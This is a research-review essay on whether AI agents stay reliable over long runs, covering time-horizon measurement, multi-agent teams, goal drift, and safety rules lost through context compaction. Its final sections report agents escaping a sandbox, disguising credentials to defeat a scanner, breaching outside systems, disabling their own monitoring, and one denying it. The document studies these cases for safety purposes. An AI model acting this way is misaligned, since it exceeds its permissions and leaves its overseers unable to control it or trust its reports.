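Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and METR warned that its task set couldn't give reliable figures above 16 hours. The longer tasks added in November address this problem only if their durations are accurate. Still, if horizons double about every four months, an estimate that is off by a factor of two misplaces a model by only about four months of progress. Inaccurate task durations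 are therefore a serious problem for anyone who needs one model's exact horizon, but less serious for the overall trend.

*How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing on statistical grounds that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so each additional task solved multiplies the horizon by a similar factor, and a steady rise in tasks solved appears as exponential growth. METR also tends to add models it expects to set records, and developers train their models on work similar to METR's tasks.

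The objection is partly right, because a small change in score can produce a large change in the horizon. But if new models had stopped solving longer tasks, the horizon would have stopped growing, whatever curve METR used. METR also found that an exponential trend fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to measuring the horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. Nobody would let an agent delete customer records if it failed half the time. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the estimate. If errors in the instructions made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent couldn't reach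 99%. These are good reasons not to publish the figure, but firms that need that level of reliability still lack the estimate.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result, and nobody else changes the system while the agent works. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. METR accepts that agents do worse on messy work and that they succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points.

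### Horizons inside the AI companies

Companies' own records are a useful check on these findings because they describe work that someone wanted done. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures that OpenAI released in November. The company's programming agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

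In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates that convert general capability scores into METR's horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

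Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, the estimates would still be three or four times too long. The gap also looks larger at the 80% threshold, where Naam finds a factor of 33. At 50%, OpenAI's success rates imply a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a fifteenth of the working week that METR's tasks suggest.

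Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress. Agents can also improve quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, as METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest. OpenAI's internal data are better evidence than METR's of how much an agent can do in a real company today, but METR's fixed tasks are better for comparing one model with the next.

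### Steady decay, compounding or derailment

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours and 35% of tasks twice as long. With a constant failure rate, they should have completed only about 21% of the longer tasks. If mistakes generally led to more mistakes, success should fall even faster than that, so these figures don't suggest strong compounding either. But OpenAI's tasks plainly mix easy and hard work, which flattens the curve and could hide both a constant failure rate and compounding errors.

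The data best fit the view that a task's content matters more than its length alone. On this view, agents fail mainly when they reach something they can't do, and longer tasks are more likely to include something like that. Errors do compound in models that answer without reasoning, but the controlled experiments give little reason to think that compounding causes most failures in models that reason. Derailment is harder to assess. If a run had the same small chance of collapsing each day, the success rate over many runs would follow Ord's curve exactly, so even a perfect fit couldn't distinguish collapses from ordinary slips.

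To tell them apart, researchers need a record of which steps were right in each run, and tasks that become longer without becoming harder. They could give the migration agent ten similar tables to convert, and then a hundred. Whenever it made a mistake, they could save the run and continue it in several copies. Some copies would keep the mistake. In others, they would repair the data but leave the faulty output in the agent's context. In the rest, they would repair the data and also remove every trace of the mistake from the context.

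If the agent then made new errors at the same rate in all the copies, the simple formula would hold for these tasks. A higher rate in the copies that kept the faulty output in context would be evidence of self-conditioning. If most copies carried on normally but a few never did anything useful again, the problem would be derailment. In that case, a harness that detects a collapsed run and restarts it from an earlier point would help more than a slightly more accurate model. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 steps for each kind of copy, or 46 continuations of 50 steps, and more if the errors come in clusters.

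## Does dividing the work among several agents help?

A model is more likely to make mistakes if its context contains its earlier ones, at least when it answers without reasoning. One way to avoid this is to give the next part of the work to a second agent with an empty context. But that agent also starts without anything the first one learned, so the team's orchestrator has to decide what to pass on.

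### What an orchestrator has to plan

Like a single agent, an orchestrator plans which actions to take and in what order, but it must also choose where to divide the task. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing it by what an agent needs to know, rather than by type of work. An agent that writes part of a program should also test that part, because it knows why it wrote the code that way. In one experiment, a team with a separate planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. By this standard, the firm has divided its migration badly, because the sub-agent that converts the records and the one that tests the billing program both need to understand the old date format.

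The orchestrator also has to schedule the parts. Dependencies determine some of the order, such as customers before orders, but not how long the orchestrator should wait. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that waits for a whole group of sub-agents to finish before it continues. This keeps coordination simple, but one slow search holds up the rest, and the lead agent can't correct a sub-agent that has gone off course.

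Each sub-agent needs a goal, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Anthropic's early lead agents gave much shorter instructions, such as telling sub-agents to research the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Finally, the orchestrator has to notice when results conflict. Software can detect that two agents have edited the same line of a file, but only a test of the combined result will reveal that one agent stores prices with tax and the other without. A vote won't settle such a conflict, because the agents know different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while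 the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other Claude models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

### One hand-over in the migration

On Friday night, the first sub-agent finds dates such as 03/04 in the order table and assumes that the month comes first. The sub-agent's converter treats the first number as the day only when it can't be a month, as in 25/04. It therefore converts 25 April correctly but turns 3 April into 4 March. After reading perhaps 150,000 tokens of records and program output, the sub-agent reports to the orchestrator in one sentence that it has converted the order table and that the row counts match.

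The report is true, but it leaves out the assumption about the month and the exception for dates that didn't fit, so the orchestrator can't pass them on. It tells the second sub-agent only that the table is ready for testing. On Sunday, some test invoices show the wrong month. The second sub-agent has no reason to doubt the data and has just rewritten the billing program, so it looks for the fault there. It makes the program swap day and month whenever both readings are possible. The tests pass because they use only old records. From Monday, the program will misdate almost every new order placed in the first twelve days of a month.

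*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports a similar failure. Eight agents were each given one step of an invoice calculation, and the team failed in all ten runs over when to round. Rounding at every step can give a different total from rounding only at the end. For example, three charges of £1.004 come to £3.00 if the agents round each one and £3.01 if they round the sum. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never agreed, because the rule lay between two steps and no agent was in charge of it.

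More conversation alone would therefore not save the migration. The orchestrator could require every report to list the assumptions behind a conversion and how many rows each assumption affects. It could also tell the second sub-agent to report suspicious data before changing the program to fit it. Putting these rules in a shared file would let every later agent read them. In Destefanis and Aste's tests with eight agents, shared files cut output tokens by about 42% on a task that needed many messages, but raised the cost of a task in which the agents already exchanged their work through files.

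### The case for a team

The plainest advantage is time. Suppose that one agent needs 50 hours for the migration and that 60% of the work can run in parallel. With k agents, the job takes

50 × (0.4 + 0.6/k) hours,

which is 35 hours for two agents and about 24 for eight, before any time spent on coordination. No number of agents can bring it below 20.

The second advantage is that each part of the work gets a fresh context, so a sub-agent can read thousands of records and return only what the others need. The third is that a separate agent can check the work. According to Anthropic, a checking agent works well in many fields because it needs only the result and the criteria, so little can get lost in the hand-over. It typically fails by running one or two tests and declaring success. A checker based on the same model may also share the worker's blind spots, so a second copy of the model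 that misread the dates might not notice the mistake. In one Anthropic programming project, 18 of 30 identical agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

Anthropic's research system has all three advantages. With Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, it did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. It found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed. But Anthropic's teams typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while its single agents use about 4 times as many. On a separate test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results, and Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem.

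Later projects used much larger teams. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, using 2 billion input tokens and costing just under $20,000. They had no orchestrator and claimed tasks by leaving a text file in a shared folder. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, a single huge program, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files and the new one only a random selection, so each agent had different failures to work on. Agents can therefore sometimes share a task that doesn't divide naturally, if someone finds a way to test its parts separately.

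Agents at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, worked poorly without a leader. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that when twenty agents of equal rank shared a task list, they achieved about as much as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the list. After the engineers removed the waiting, the agents still avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then separated planners, who create tasks, from workers, who complete them. Hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor says its experiments used trillions of tokens in total.

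Neither project had a single agent attempt the same job for comparison. Anthropic did compare a team of agents with agents working independently. The team's 45 agents shared a forum while searching 15 software projects for security flaws, and found 266 using 27 million tokens. The independent agents searched assigned sections and found 21 using 6.5 million. The team therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3, but roughly half of the team's flaws were outside the sections assigned to the independent agents. Without those, the team's rate falls to about 5, which Anthropic considers comparable. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the methods complement each other.

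### Comparisons with equal budgets

Researchers have to give a team and a single agent the same amount of computation to find out whether the team helps for any reason other than its larger budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team in this way, using nine models and six benchmarks. The agents in each team shared the same number of turns that the single agent had.

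| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Choosing the best of four kinds of team after seeing the results makes teams look better than they are, and the small differences in the middle of the table could easily be chance. The differences at the extremes are too large to be chance. Even the worst kind of team raised success in financial analysis by 57%, and the worst kind in Minecraft lowered it by 70%.

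In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and none had to wait for the others. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted an item by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team would have one agent research the recipe, a second check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting. Messages between the agents used up turns they needed for the work.

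Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents start to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is much less certain than the effect of dependencies. They calculated it by dividing one fitted coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236, and the 95% interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The table also contains exceptions, since office work gained a little despite a high single-agent success rate and command-line work hardly gained despite a low one. The paper also reports that errors grow 17-fold in teams whose agents don't communicate, but this figure measures extra computation. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

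Other controlled comparisons mostly favour the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. With equal reasoning budgets, the single agent did as well or better unless its use of its context had deteriorated. This supports the argument for fresh contexts, but only where such deterioration occurs. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent playing all the roles in turn could match a team built on the same model, at a lower cost. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of planner, executor and critic only matched the single agent, even with two to three times the computation. *PACE* (2026) lists several more studies in which debate between agents lost its advantage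 once the budgets were equal.

Programming work can be harder to divide among agents than it seems. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two agents one new feature each to add to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy and could learn of the other's changes only through messages. Teams based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. Letting the agents exchange messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. The agents left questions unanswered, broke promises about who would change what, and misjudged each other's plans.

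These models are old, and newer ones coordinate better. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together, agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes and merged few of them. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because they avoided editing the same files. Only agents based on Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged their work, and the games were poor with every model.

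### Safety problems that no agent owns

A team can also finish its work and make worse choices than a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all based on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least

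(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient,

so the agents had to sacrifice one goal to some extent.

The teams sacrificed more lives than the single agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap did not always grow with the model's ability. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

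Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had a language model read the records of the sepsis runs and note whether any agent tested the complete program, found harm to patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each difference in safety remained between runs that matched on all three points.

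| Compared with the ordinary team | Additional cases caught (percentage points) | Difference left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random and the model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

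The evidence for the remedies is stronger, because the researchers varied them. One remedy was to make one of the eight programmers a safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. Together with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements, this brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level with every model. In the recommender task, teams using Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short of that level. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety, and neither did telling every programmer to feel personally responsible.

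Giving an agent a title seems to achieve little by itself. Destefanis and Aste told one agent in each team that it was the coordinator and found no reliable gain in success. Their coordinator had no particular result to check and no special powers, which may explain why the outcome differed from that of the safety lead. So in the migration, an agent responsible for the archived accounts should be required to count them before the deletion and be able to stop it.

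### When each user has a separate agent

The members of those teams at least shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents in 77 scenarios, where each agent served a different person but all drew on a shared resource. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. The results below are for the two Claude models, with teams that could exchange messages.

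| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for code changes (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar (urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, where groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

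The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 members, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents were more active, but they stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did.

With the food orders and trips, other agents almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed Opus 5 runs unchanged, 45.5% succeeded. Letting only a lead agent place the order barely changed the success rate (47.4%), but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%. A lead agent did help with the computing budget, where the team had lacked an agent to set priorities.

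Separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from relatives raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with the coordinator's 84.3%. But the coordinator had worked without those instructions, so the comparison isn't fair. In many real cases, a coordinator that sees everyone's requests is also impossible because the users belong to different organisations or want privacy. If the agents' instructions are incompatible, coordination can fail altogether. When Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, they began to sabotage one another's work.

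### When to prefer a team

A team of agents is worth trying if they can work on parts of a task without constant communication, if the parts together need more information than one context can hold, or if a deadline justifies the extra tokens. The team also needs a way to test the combined result and an agent with the responsibility and authority to act on what the test shows. If each step depends on the last, a single agent is better.

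The evidence that dependencies matter is fairly strong, because Kim and colleagues' controlled comparison agrees with what Carlini and Anthropic's engineers observed in practice. There is no comparably firm rule for how many agents to use, because the controlled comparisons used small teams and short tasks, and the reports on large teams that ran for days didn't compare them with a single agent. The safety results come from a few constructed tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so their remedy may not work for other models.

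For the migration, this evidence favours starting with one agent. It should convert and test the trial batch, then write down the rules for dates and rounding. Several agents could then convert the remaining tables in parallel using those rules, and a separate agent could test the result before anything is deleted.

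## Do goals and safety limits survive a long run?

The firm states its goal and its one rule on Friday evening, and both must still apply to the deletion on Sunday night, whether one agent does the migration or several share it. A run can go wrong in three ways even when each step looks reasonable.

An agent can gradually depart from its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. For example, the orchestrator is supposed to move the records correctly, but after a Saturday spent on failing billing tests, it may start editing records just to make the tests pass. The agent can also keep its goal but forget a limit, such as the rule about archived accounts. Or it can remember both and still go beyond what it was allowed to do to reach the goal. If a table is locked and the agent finds an administrator's password in an old settings file, it may use the password to finish on time.

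According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift is hard to correct while it happens because each step towards it is plausible on its own, and a check at the end may find it only after a lot of wasted work. Drift is also hard to define because a long-running agent has to adapt its subgoals, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard criterion for telling adaptation from drift.

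### Pressure to change goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made drift measurable by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which stood for three months, it bought and sold shares. Meanwhile it received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, news of more successful competitors and distracting technical questions, and if it gave in, it read praise for its new direction. No message ever told it to change its goal. The drift score is

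drift = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_b is the share of the budget that the agent put into suitable companies when left alone, and φ_e is the share under pressure. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had drift scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. With emissions as the goal, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" cut the scores sharply, so some of the apparent drift was probably a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A fund manager who hears from worried stakeholders may well conclude that emissions matter too.

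In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until a set condition was met, then return to its real goal of low emissions and sell its shares in polluting companies. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with 64 steps of pursuing profit, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. Agents generally drifted more through inaction, such as keeping old shares, than through action, such as buying the wrong ones.

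Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier messages with nonsense, the agents drifted more as it accumulated. This suggests that agents copy their past behaviour, much as models that answer without reasoning repeat their past errors, but most of the correlations used to support this explanation were not statistically significant.

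Newer models resist this pressure, but some still drift when they take over from a model that has drifted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step test with profit as the goal and found almost no drift in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B. The models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but pursued it imperfectly. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to it.

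When the inherited run included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time. The other models typically invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings. Menon and colleagues also tested changing the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude with reasoning usually switched.

Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first and came under pressure to put the sickest first. Most models recovered there, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Each of these experiments used only 5 or 10 runs and offered a choice between two goals, so the results don't show how often agents drift in ordinary work. They do suggest being cautious about giving a new agent the full transcript of a run that has gone wrong.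 In the migration, it would be safer to give the new agent a clean statement of the goal and a list of completed tables.

### Drift towards trained values

In the emergency room, an agent that drifted would have treated the sickest patients first, which many people would prefer. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents drift more readily towards values they learned in training. Programming agents were given 12 requests in a row and one rule that favoured, for example, speed over security. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite priority.

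GPT-5 mini at first followed a rule to skip a repeated security check, which was meant to save time. Under pressure from the comments, it broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. When the rule instead required the check, agents rarely skipped it. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy when a rule required them to pass on users' data without anonymising it, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. The study covers only three small models, with ten runs per condition.

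An agent that refuses to weaken security may help its employer, but the same tendency can lead it to break a legitimate rule. Suppose the old customer table contains a comment that privacy law requires the firm to erase former customers' data. The orchestrator might then delete the archived accounts to protect people, even though the firm may be keeping them for a tax audit.

An agent can also drift by finishing only part of its task, even if it never does anything forbidden. For example, a migration agent might stop after moving most of the tables. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct, valid items from software projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 often collected 50 items, but when asked for 100 they succeeded in only 3 of 9 runs per condition. The failures the researchers measured include submitting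 duplicates and declaring the job finished too early.

### Rules lost in a summary

Suppose the orchestrator's context fills up on Saturday afternoon and the harness compacts it. A summary written to keep the work moving would list the copied tables, the failing tests and the remaining steps, the last of which is deleting the old records. It might well leave out the archived accounts, because no step so far has involved them. On Sunday the tests pass, and the orchestrator deletes the whole table as planned.

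*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens. Each test gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. A program checked what the agent did. Each percentage for a single model comes from 27 runs.

| Model | Violations with rule visible | Violations after compaction | Violations with no rule given |
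|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

Chen suggests that losing a rule can be worse than never having one, because two models did worse after compaction than with no rule. But there were so few runs that those differences could easily be chance, and on average the models did better after compaction than with no rule.

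The evidence that the missing rule causes the violations is much stronger. Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but did so in 38% of cases when the summary left it out. With GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations 60% of the time, and putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero. GLM-5.1's good result in the table came from its own summaries. On the firm-specific tasks, it broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used those summaries and 53% when it used DeepSeek's.

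Shorter summaries lose more rules. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated summarizing adds to the risk. If a rule has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them, and a run lasting a weekend could easily need that many.

The loss mostly affects rules that a model has no other reason to follow. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for a firm's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models also learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The rule about archived accounts is vulnerable because deleting old copies is a normal part of a migration, and only the firm's instruction forbids part of it.

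The most effective remedy was to keep the rule out of the summary. With constraint pinning, the harness stores the rule's exact wording separately and puts it back after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and used about 47 tokens. Agents with a pinned rule also completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, so they hadn't become too cautious. Keeping the rule in a protected system message worked equally well, as did a form of compaction that always keeps the oldest messages. Labelling outside text as untrusted didn't help, because a label can't restore a missing rule.

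Pinning works only if the rule is explicit enough to quote and the agent knows who is allowed to change it. When a later message falsely claimed the operator's authority to withdraw the rule, agents with a pinned rule broke it in 17% of runs, and a warning against such claims only lowered this to 10%. Chen concludes that real changes to the rule should reach the agent through a separate channel that ordinary text can't imitate.

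The tests used tight word limits and ended by asking directly for the forbidden action, so 30% isn't an estimate for everyday use. But even a rare failure can be serious, since an agent can delete an archive in a single action.

### Limits that nobody stated

Pinning would not have helped if the firm had never mentioned archived accounts. A human administrator would probably still have checked what was in the table and whether a backup existed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether agents take this kind of care. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user doesn't say to keep active projects and files without a backup, but an agent can identify these files by looking.

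The benchmark has 205 such scenarios, covering unstated goals, irreversible damage, privacy and the needs of users with disabilities. A language model simulates a phone or computer and follows hidden rules about what each action does. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3%.

That figure makes agents look worse than they would on a random sample of requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. They also required that at least one model pass and that two independent experts agree the hidden requirement was fair and discoverable. The failures are therefore mostly real lapses, though the rate is a poor measure of how common they are. Better memory would not prevent them, since the agent never had the information and didn't look for it.

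### False records in memory

Someone can also plant a false record in an agent's long-term memory, and that record can influence later sessions after the text it came from is no longer in the agent's context. In the migration, a false note that the manager had approved the deletion could do as much damage as losing the firm's rule.

The main defences limit what a record can do. A system can store where each record came from, refuse to treat text from web pages or tool results as instructions, and keep operators' rules where no conversation can change them. Chen also recommends treating the program that writes summaries as exposed to outside influence, because it reads whatever the agent has read. If the manager's approval is stored in a separate field, a false note can't authorise the deletion.

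### OpenAI's disclosures

The experiments on drift and forgotten rules use invented situations. OpenAI's reports from 2026 describe real agents, and most of these overreached.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions asked participants to publish on a public site. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the result. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner, and wrote in its reasoning that this was the purpose.

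OpenAI paused access to the model, added training and monitoring, and then restored access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

A larger incident happened the same month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to solve cybersecurity exercises in isolation. They found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages.

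Some agents kept working for days after they had the right answer, because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. Others stopped working on their own exercise and collected access and credentials for the group. One agent recognised it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

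An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government site while researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. When the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and reached files that weren't public. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the breach happened on 18 June, OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, and the government heard about it on 10 September. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the portal held only aggregate data and that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

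In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring, and that one had then denied it. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but admits it has no "satisfying explanation". CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company hasn't yet determined whether the agents were overzealous or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Even if overzealousness explains the weakened monitoring, it doesn't easily explain why one agent denied it.

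These cases show what agents can do, but not how often they do it. Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, so a company with many published cases may be looking harder for them. The rate may be falling. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. However, one of the two agents that weakened monitoring ran on Astra.

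### Lost information, rewarded persistence or a changed objective

Lost information is the best-supported explanation for forgotten limits, because restoring the rule stopped the violations. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. It reports that training them to remember kept a model within its limits for longer, but it made other changes at about the same time. Lost information can't explain the agent that disguised a credential to defeat a scanner, or the one that noted its lack of permission, because both had the relevant facts.

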